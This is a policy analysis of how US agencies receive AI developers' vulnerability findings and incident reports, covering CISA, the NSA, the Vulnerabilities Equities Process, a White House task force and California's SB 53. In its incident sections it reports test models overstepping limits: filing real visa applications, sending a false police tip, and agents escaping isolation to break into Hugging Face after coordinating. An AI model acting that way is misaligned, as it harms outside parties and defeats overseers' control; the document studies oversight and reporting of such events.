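On the day of that partial release, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It launched the model broadly on July 9. Forlini reported that Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it that month. The companies and the government were therefore following something like the order's procedure before the framework was finished.

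### Other routes for a single flaw

A developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software doesn't have to use Gold Eagle. The simplest course is to tell only the software's maker. A developer might bring in the government if the maker doesn't answer, if the flaw affects many products, or if hackers are already using it.

#### CISA

CISA has long run a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. When someone reports a flaw, CISA checks it, contacts the software's makers, and agrees with them on a fix and a date. It publishes an advisory once users can protect themselves. If the makers don't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact them. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but publishing an unfixed flaw also alerts attackers.

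CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which covers problems in AI systems themselves, on January 14, 2025, six days before Trump took office. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of agencies and companies, wrote the playbook after two practice exercises. It contains checklists for voluntarily reporting an incident or vulnerability and explains how CISA analyzes reports and passes them to partners.

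A company that reports this way can label the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention among security professionals. Red restricts information to participants in the exchange, amber lets them share it with people in their organization and its clients who need to know, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. The labels are not legally binding, but security staff in many agencies recognize them, so they give the developer more influence over onward distribution than its own "do not forward" notice would.

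The main doubt about this route is CISA's standing. CISA had no access to Mythos in April, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that it was absent from the White House's new AI security group in October. But companies can fix most flaws in ordinary software without access to a frontier model, and CISA has far more practice than Treasury in getting them to do so.

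#### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (unrelated to the agency with the same initials) protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities. A company that follows the law's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and keeps its trade secret protection. The government must also withhold the information from FOIA requesters.

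The law is unusual in listing the federal recipients:

- Commerce
- Defense
- Energy
- Homeland Security
- Justice
- Treasury
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

Companies normally submit indicators through a Homeland Security system, which automatically passes them to the other six agencies. A developer's report submitted this way can therefore reach the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Health and Human Services is not one of the seven.

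A developer that contacts the NSA directly may not be protected from lawsuits. That protection generally depends on using the Homeland Security system, with exceptions such as talking to one's own regulator. The president can designate another agency to run a second system, but the law explicitly excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. Congress evidently wanted a civilian agency to receive companies' reports first, though it let the NSA read them afterward.

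The law also covers some AI findings much more clearly than others. A flaw in a web browser is plainly an indicator, but a test result showing that a model has become twice as good at finding such flaws probably isn't, because it doesn't identify any particular threat or weakness.

These protections may no longer apply. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored them that November. It later extended them, but K&L Gates noted in July that they were authorized only through September 30, 2026. A senior official told reporters at Gold Eagle's launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Public accounts of the clearinghouse from the summer predate the deadline, so a developer's lawyers would need to check whether Congress acted in time before relying on the law. Information that companies shared while the law was in force should stay protected either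 way.

#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government sometimes prefers to leave a flaw unfixed. The NSA can use an unknown flaw in a foreign ministry's email software to read the ministry's messages, but American companies may run the same software. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In November 2017, the White House published the public rules for this process in a charter, which also has a classified annex.

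An agency that discovers a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, as secretariat, notifies the other members, which have five business days to respond. The members include Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, State, Justice, Defense, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the members disagree, a board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision at least once a year.

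The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The office did not report how many flaws the government kept secret, so readers can infer little about how often the NSA succeeds when it argues for keeping a flaw secret.

A flaw enters the process only if it is "newly discovered" and not "publicly known", and the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it. Whether the process covers an AI developer's finding therefore depends on who heard first:

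| Situation | Does the process apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer reports a flaw in its own product | No, because the maker already knows |
| The developer's model finds a flaw in another company's software, and the developer tells that company first | No, for the same reason |
| The developer tells the government first | Unclear |
| NSA staff find the flaw themselves, using the developer's model | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

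The third case is unclear because a flaw counts as new under the charter when the government "discovers" it, and the charter doesn't specify whether learning of it from a company qualifies. The purpose of the process suggests that it should, since the NSA would be just as tempted to keep the flaw secret, and users would be in just as much danger, whoever found it.

The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers or incident response from the process if the government intends to disclose them quickly. This exemption should cover most of what Gold Eagle receives. The charter's definition of a vulnerability also excludes poor configuration, misuse of a product's normal features and products designed without any security.

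The most important exemption for AI developers allows a nondisclosure agreement or memorandum of understanding with an outside partner to limit the government's decision to disclose a flaw. Executive Order 14409 requires nondisclosure terms for government access to models. These terms are supposed to protect the partner, but if they are too broad, they could prevent the government from warning the maker of a vulnerable product. A developer could avoid this by insisting that its agreement let either side report flaws to the affected company. Telling that company before the government is safer still, since it takes the decision away from the board and gets the repair started.

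### Whether the NSA should decide

The main argument for the NSA is its competence. Its staff break into foreign networks and help defend American ones, so they can judge better than almost anyone whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended system. They already have classified facilities, and they know secret techniques they can use to build tests that developers can't train their models on. The institute, with its small budget, could not easily reproduce any of this.

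Before the executive order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

One objection is that the NSA helps write the test and then decides who passes. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" and wrote that a developer can decline to join the program but can't refuse the label. The order gives a developer no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has overrated its model, and the developer may not learn the model's score.

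The label has little formal effect because the order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* replies that the June export controls made the arrangement voluntary "in name only", since OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. There is no public evidence that an NSA determination has led to an export control, but after June a sensible developer would worry that one could.

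The other objection is that the NSA might itself use whatever it finds. The New York Times reported in August that the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency with early access to a powerful model has a reason not to disclose the flaws it discovers, and the order does not require it to. The framework's terms on "use" might forbid withholding them, but those terms are also secret.

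This second objection is much weaker for scores of a model's hacking ability than for software flaws. The NSA has good reason to judge accurately how well a model can hack. Its interests conflict with other people's mainly when it holds an unpatched flaw in software that Americans use. CISA or the software's maker should therefore be told about such flaws promptly, whatever the NSA does with the model.

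Officials could make the threshold more open without publishing the test. Tech Policy Press suggests that they keep the red-team benchmarks classified and add a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also let the NSA run the tests but give the final decision to the National Cyber Director, who does not collect foreign intelligence. The NSA's director must already consult that official before deciding, so the change would mostly reverse their roles.

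## Incident reports, intelligence agencies and the White House

Executive Order 14409 gives developers a way to show the government what a model can do before its release, but it has no procedure for reporting incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test. In October 2026 the White House began demanding incident reports too, through a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence. The White House sternly warned companies before deciding where they should send the reports or who would read them.

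### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), head the group, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, share the leadership with them. The members also include Vance, Bessent, David Sacks and the defense secretary. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune.

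None of these officials comes from Commerce or Homeland Security, the departments that contain the institute and CISA.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and is supposed to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That makes the deadline February 12, 2027. The Force has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks, which will cover threats to computer systems and essential services, the misuse of biology and other technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and the problem of keeping models under control and holding someone accountable for them.

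Some work was divided up at the first meeting. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the safety accord that companies signed in September, and Michael is building the system through which developers will report incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

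### What developers are supposed to report

The Force's first case involved a model that Anthropic was testing. In October, the company disclosed that the model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had stayed secure. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

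The Force replied that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The day after the Force's first meeting, the institute, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the practices the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

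NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An unauthorized payment could qualify, even if the agent never hacks anything. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

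The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a jailbreak is not a control incident. The Force wants to hear about jailbreaks anyway.

| | The Force's demand | The joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Incidents involving a developer's models, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Control incidents and near-misses |
| Who receives it | Undecided. Michael is designing the process | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
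| Legal force | A warning of consequences, with no published rule behind it | Voluntary |

A developer whose agent escapes from a test could therefore report the same event through both routes. There appears to be no published rule on whether the Force would pass its copy to the institute or CISA, or whether they would pass theirs to the Force. In November, NIST still listed sharing incident information as future work.

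#### How fast is "immediately"?

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. According to Hoefer, the police complained of a delay of about two months.

Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. If a duty to disclose incidents immediately started at discovery, it would have saved days, or perhaps a week or two. If it started at the incident, Anthropic could not have complied. The Force's public statements don't make clear which it means. Better monitoring would probably have helped the police more than a stricter deadline.

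#### Who could use a report against the company

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information.

The Force's leadership makes this problem worse. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Michael's department is a large customer that has already blacklisted one developer. Trade secret protections would do little to keep a report from the FTC's staff, because enforcing consumer protection law is a lawful government purpose.

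Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, reports that the Force advised agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The post relies on an unnamed official, so it is weak evidence for a change this large. Even if it is right, advice to federal agencies would not bind a state attorney general or stop a private lawsuit.

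### CISA's absence

Power companies, water utilities and hospitals already know to call CISA about a cyberattack. Its absence from the Force is odd because Trump told the group to coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organizations, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Experts told Geller that the group could stumble at this without CISA.

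CISA also tested a draft of its AI incident playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI, in the second exercise of its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued more generally in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation would need collaboration with major stakeholders, including the government.

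The administration does not appear to have explained the omission. One possible defense is that Cairncross can bring CISA in when the Force needs it. CISA also co-wrote the October guidance and is one of the three agencies named to receive incident reports under it, but it is not in the group of officials designing the main reporting system.

CISA may eventually get a mandatory reporting system of its own. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, required the agency to write a rule requiring infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, Mascellino (2026) reported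 in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

That rule would fit AI incidents only partly, because it is about attacks on computer systems. A model that files visa applications on a working public website has not obviously attacked anything. The joint guidance likewise distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from control incidents, which originate with an AI system.

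### The institute's reporting line to the White House

The institute has no seat on the Force either, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the report, which ABC News carried on November 8, did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

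Reuters had reported in October that officials from the institute would move to the White House. Moving staff would be a bigger change than asking them to report to it. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same plan, or one of them may be slightly wrong.

No public document shows what "report" covers. The institute's officials might give the White House a weekly briefing on their work, in which case a few more people would learn their conclusions. They might instead send each evaluation to the White House first, so that it would see the findings before the specialist agencies and possibly before the developer.

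Critics fear that the administration could politicize decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

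The institute was never independent in a strong legal sense. Its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President, so a president could already have suppressed a finding through that chain. The best reason to worry about the arrangement is that informal pressure can consist of a telephone call, while the formal chain leaves records and involves officials who might object.

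The argument about prominence also has some merit. The institute cannot make the NSA or the Energy Department share a result, and a call from the White House might succeed where a request from Commerce had failed. But that added influence would depend on the White House's interest in the subject and could disappear with the next change of staff.

Who can later find out about the findings also depends on which office receives them. The Office of the National Cyber Director handles requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The act does not cover the president's immediate staff, so a memo written there would be much harder to obtain. The act would still cover NIST's own copy of a finding.

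### What intelligence agencies receive

Clayton chairs the Force, and in that role he may receive reports about what American companies' models have done. He is also Director of National Intelligence, a separate job in which he coordinates agencies that mostly watch foreign governments and groups, including those that try to steal from AI companies.

#### Hazard findings and threat information

A hazard finding is about the company's model and usually goes from the company to the government. An example would be a developer telling the NSA that its model can disable a power station's controls. Threat information is about somebody who might attack the company, and it usually goes the other way, as it would if the FBI told the developer that foreign hackers have an engineer's password.

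Hazard findings and threat warnings also need different protection. The sensitive part of a hazard finding is typically a company secret or a dangerous method. In a threat warning, it is often how the government learned of the threat, perhaps from an informant or an intercepted message. Agencies can often remove that part and send the company an unclassified warning. The dangerous part of a hazard finding is harder to remove because specialists tend to need it.

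NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange in two or more directions for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body. An intelligence agency that "works with" an AI company may only be sharing information in this sense, so news of such a partnership is weak evidence that the agency gets the company's test results.

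Some incident reports contain information about both the attackers and the model's capabilities. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. An intelligence agency could learn from this account about the hackers and about how much of an attack the model could carry out. Anthropic said it had coordinated with the authorities but did not name them.

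#### The Director, the FBI and the CIA

| Body | Documented role | Does it receive hazard findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Assesses foreign threats to AI developers, and chairs the Force | Possibly, through the Force. No rule is public |
| FBI | Investigates computer crimes and foreign spying in the United States | Possibly, when an incident may also be a crime |
| CIA | Collects intelligence abroad, and has a vote on whether the government discloses software flaws | No public evidence of a direct route |

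The Director's office worked on threats to AI companies before the Force existed. In 2021, the office's counterintelligence center chose AI as one of five technology sectors to warn about foreign spying. NSM-25 required the office to identify the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to exploit them. NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum but kept the Director among the officials who work with companies to prevent theft.

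Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued by Obama in 2016, divides the response to a significant cyber incident among three agencies. The FBI leads the investigation of those responsible, Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps the victim repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The directive was written for incidents that have a culprit to pursue. If the culprit is an American company's own AI agent, the company would be reporting its own conduct to criminal investigators.

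The CIA is unlikely to be the first agency to receive an American developer's finding, because by law it has no police powers or internal security functions. Another agency could still pass it a finding that, for example, helped explain the goals of a foreign weapons program.

Intelligence agencies also have special rules for information about Americans, including American companies. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence activities, allows agencies to keep information about a company when the company has consented to its collection, under procedures that the Attorney General approves. A developer that voluntarily submits a report has presumably given some consent, and it would be sensible for the developer to state in writing what that consent covers.

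### California's reports

The clearest rules on confidentiality are in a California state law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which in some cases could be the FBI.

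The law as enacted allows, but does not require, the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general to send the reports to the federal government. It does not specify which federal agency should get them. Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

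Officials in Sacramento could therefore send a report to Clayton, CISA or the institute without the developer's consent. There is apparently no public record of this happening.

California could also stop receiving the information. SB 53 allows the state to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers could then comply by following that document instead. The document doesn't have to include any reporting to the state. If Michael's process became a published standard and California accepted it, developers might report to the federal government and no longer to the state.

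The main limitation is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behavior

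### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents were later found to have been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that members of Congress demanded action.

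According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified European Union authorities. California officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The public record does not appear to show which US federal agency learned of it first, when, or whether that agency heard from OpenAI, Hugging Face or the press.

At least one US agency probably heard directly, but unlike the notice in Brussels, this is not documented. OpenAI had worked with the institute for nearly two years, and companies that suffer a break-in often call the FBI. Either company could have told an agency without announcing it.

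The gap is less mysterious once the reporting routes are set side by side.

| Route | In force in July 2026? | Would it have produced a report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Officials said the law did not require one |
| The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information | Yes | Only if a company volunteered |
| CISA's mandatory reporting rule | No, and still unfinished in November | Perhaps, if the final rule covered either company |
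| The Force's demand for immediate disclosure | No, it began in October | Yes, if OpenAI complied |
| The joint guidance | No, it appeared in October | Yes, if OpenAI chose to follow it |

California's answer is understandable, since there is no sign that the intrusion killed or injured anyone. Whether the incident met the fourth part of the state's definition is more arguable. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether they would escape. The state would also have had to find that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GovAI treats the case as evidence of important gaps in the reporting regimes. That seems right, since one company's agents can break into another company without triggering the state's main reporting duty.

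Under the October guidance, the intrusion would clearly be a control incident, since NSA's examples include agents that exploit vulnerabilities to gain unauthorized access. For Hugging Face, it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so the two companies could have sent different reports about it to different agencies.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that recent failures at the leading labs came from faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and that Congress could create a reporting system. If that diagnosis is right, CISA should read the reports, because it has spent years helping organizations fix badly configured systems. If the agents' willingness to cooperate in an attack was the more important discovery, the institute should read them too, since it tests how models behave. A report on Hugging Face would have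 been useful to both, which is a good reason to require Michael's new system to send each a copy.

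## What comes back out, and how to check the chain

No published rule entitles developers to learn what the government concluded from their findings. The rescinded 2024 memorandum made the institute responsible for telling developers about dangerous results. Executive Order 14409 only lets agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". The public hears even less, because in June 2026 administration officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a finding reached someone who could use it, though an auditor or a congressional committee could find out.

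### What the developer hears back

Feedback from unclassified testing can be quick and specific. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which would have been difficult if CAISI had sent only a score. Anthropic refined its nuclear classifier over several rounds of comments from the NNSA. These examples show that government feedback can change a safeguard, but not how often it does, because both come from the companies, which have little reason to publicize advice they ignored.

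Feedback from the classified cyber reviews is much less certain. In a letter included in his office's press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, interpreted the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If he is right, the director, who decides whether a model is covered, also decides how much to explain to its developer.

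A developer that asks whether its model is covered should at least get a yes or a no. But a yes alone would not help the developer fix anything, because it would not know whether its model was unusually good at finding flaws, exploiting them, or moving through a network afterward.

Officials can tell a company without cleared staff more than that if they write an unclassified version. They could describe the general type of problem and how urgent it is, recommend a change, and later confirm whether the change worked. They could also point to a public test that measures something similar. For example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A developer can run it after every change without seeing anything classified, though a model might improve on the public test and still fail the classified one.

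Giving a few employees security clearances would only partly solve the problem. A cleared employee who learns the classified reason for a change can't explain it to the uncleared engineers who probably maintain the safeguard. Somebody in the government would still have to write an instruction that those engineers could read.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the cyber order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and the instruction is not public, so its exact scope is unknown. CAISI was expected to continue testing models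 internally and working with other agencies.

The institute had never published much about American models. In 2024, as AISI, it released its joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute. It later published evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI, covering DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, so most of its results were apparently private even before the halt.

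Several publications have appeared since:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Results for a Chinese model, with scores for named American ones |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | Cyber results for a Chinese model |
| October 16 | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for developers |
| October 28 | DualChem, released by Scale | A chemistry benchmark |
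| November 24 | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Test methods |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced the draft guide, came out two weeks after ABC News carried a report in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That claim was therefore too sweeping. But NIST listed no new model evaluation in its AI news between the Kimi K3 assessment and December 5. That list is incomplete, because it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment.

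The two July assessments might mean that officials exempted Chinese models, approved these reports individually, or relaxed the pause. An exemption for Chinese models seems the most likely, since the institute's job includes assessing foreign systems. Even so, CAISI disclosed a good deal about American models in the first of them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible steps on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. (The document is dated July 8 but quotes a share value from July 17, so someone evidently finished or revised it later.)

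The text of the second assessment discloses less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. It gives an average of 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Officials may have become more careful about American results within two weeks, or the joint authors may just have preferred a shorter comparison.

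#### The administration's case

The administration does not appear to have published a full justification. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why one agency had to stop publishing. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

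There is a reasonable argument for a short pause. A detailed public evaluation could tell attackers which model to use. It could also conflict with the NSA's classified judgment of the same model, leaving companies unsure which one to follow. Officials might want to settle who announces what before publishing anything else. This argument is weaker after six months, and officials apparently did not consider every benchmark result too dangerous to release, since the GLM-5.2 assessment included Mythos scores.

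Rivalry inside the government is another possible explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that month. But no public evidence shows that rivalry caused the halt.

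#### The objections from Congress

Senator Budd's objection was the mildest. In a letter signed on June 26 and released four days later, he praised the NSA's expertise and asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open results benefit future researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. In July, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the kind of report Budd had praised, but nothing public connects them to his letter.

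Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13. The letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked for answers by September 1 to four questions:

- Why had two directors left, a web page about testing agreements disappeared, and the reports stopped?
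- How would the department respond to Kimi K3's security problems?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda?

The last question was about a narrower halt, to publishing whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate this and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports the complaint, since it covers capabilities, cyber, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda or censorship.

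Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, were more concerned with capacity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their October 13 letter to Clayton and Kratsios. In it, they asked that the institute have enough money and technical expertise to keep up with new models, and that the Energy Department and its laboratories be able to test models independently. Cantwell had argued for government-led testing at an earlier hearing, according to *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

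The two senators also wanted universities and other qualified outsiders to test models. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) gives an example of why this might help. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's invitation. Nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss. Such outside testing is useful, but it can't replace testing that doesn't require the developer's permission.

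There appears to be no public reply to any of the three letters. The White House's November statement to the Associated Press was about the Super Intelligence Force, not the institute. Other requests were about the secrecy of the pre-release reviews. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats criticized the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the unpublished framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

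Budd and Khanna asked what the institute could publish and who was running it. Neither asked which agencies were receiving the unpublished results.

### How an overseer could check

An overseer could learn most of what matters from four records:

- a log of everyone who received a finding, including visitors who saw it on a screen
- the dates when the institute received it and when each recipient did
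- the reason for each decision to give or refuse access
- confirmation that a recipient acted on it, or decided that no action was necessary

Some of these records may exist. The August framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who uses a developer's model, but those logs would not show who was told the results. The institute has not said publicly whether it tracks recipients.

The following log is invented, but it shows how the records could reveal a problem.

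| Finding | Reached the institute | Reached another agency | People given the full finding | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's filter fails | March 2 | Never | 4 | Developer fixed it on March 3 |
| A model gives expert advice about a toxic chemical | March 2 | Never | 4 | None |
| A model finds a flaw in hospital software | March 4 | March 5 | 212 | Patch released on March 20 |
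| An unreleased model helps beginners with biology | March 6 | April 24 | 9 | Read, two weeks after the model's launch on April 10 |
| A model is unusually good at purifying chemicals | March 9 | March 10 | 3 | "Received, thank you" |

#### No recipient

The institute never shared the advice about a toxic chemical, and nobody recorded a decision about it, which looks like a failure. It didn't share the finding about the broken filter either, but the developer repaired the filter the next day, so no other agency had anything to do. An overseer couldn't tell these cases apart by counting unshared findings, but could if the institute wrote down its reason for not sharing each one.

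#### Too many recipients

It is hard to believe that 212 people needed full details of a hospital software flaw more than two weeks before a patch was available. A few engineers needed the details, but most hospitals needed only a warning and a temporary way to protect themselves. The overseer should look for the same reason for access pasted next to dozens of names, and for full copies sent to people who needed only a one-paragraph summary. The number of readers matters much less after most users have installed the patch.

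#### Late delivery

The biology result took 49 days to reach another agency, and by then customers had been using the model for two weeks. An average could hide a delay like this. If nine findings arrive in two days each and a tenth takes 60 days, the average is 7.8 days, which sounds acceptable. The overseer should look at the slowest cases and compare each delivery with the date that mattered, such as a launch or a patch release.

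#### The wrong expertise

The purification result was delivered faster than anything else in the log except the software flaw, but it may have achieved nothing. Its three readers might all work in an agency's AI office, with no chemist among them. This is a realistic danger because the public lists of TRAINS members include the Defense Department's AI office but not its chemical weapons specialists. The usual sign of this failure is a polite acknowledgment with no follow-up questions. An overseer could check for it by asking the readers what the result means and what they would do differently because of it.

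#### When the log is wrong

The institute's log will miss some readers, such as the supervisor who receives a visiting chemist's memo, so the overseer should ask the receiving agencies for their own lists. If the institute has recorded six readers at Homeland Security and the department's email shows 30, 24 people received the finding without the institute's knowledge.

An overseer could also send a harmless, invented finding through the system and see where it goes. Only a few senior officials would know it was a test. This would catch problems that officials had never written down. It would take some care, because a realistic fake could waste specialists' time or cause a false alarm.

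### Who could ask

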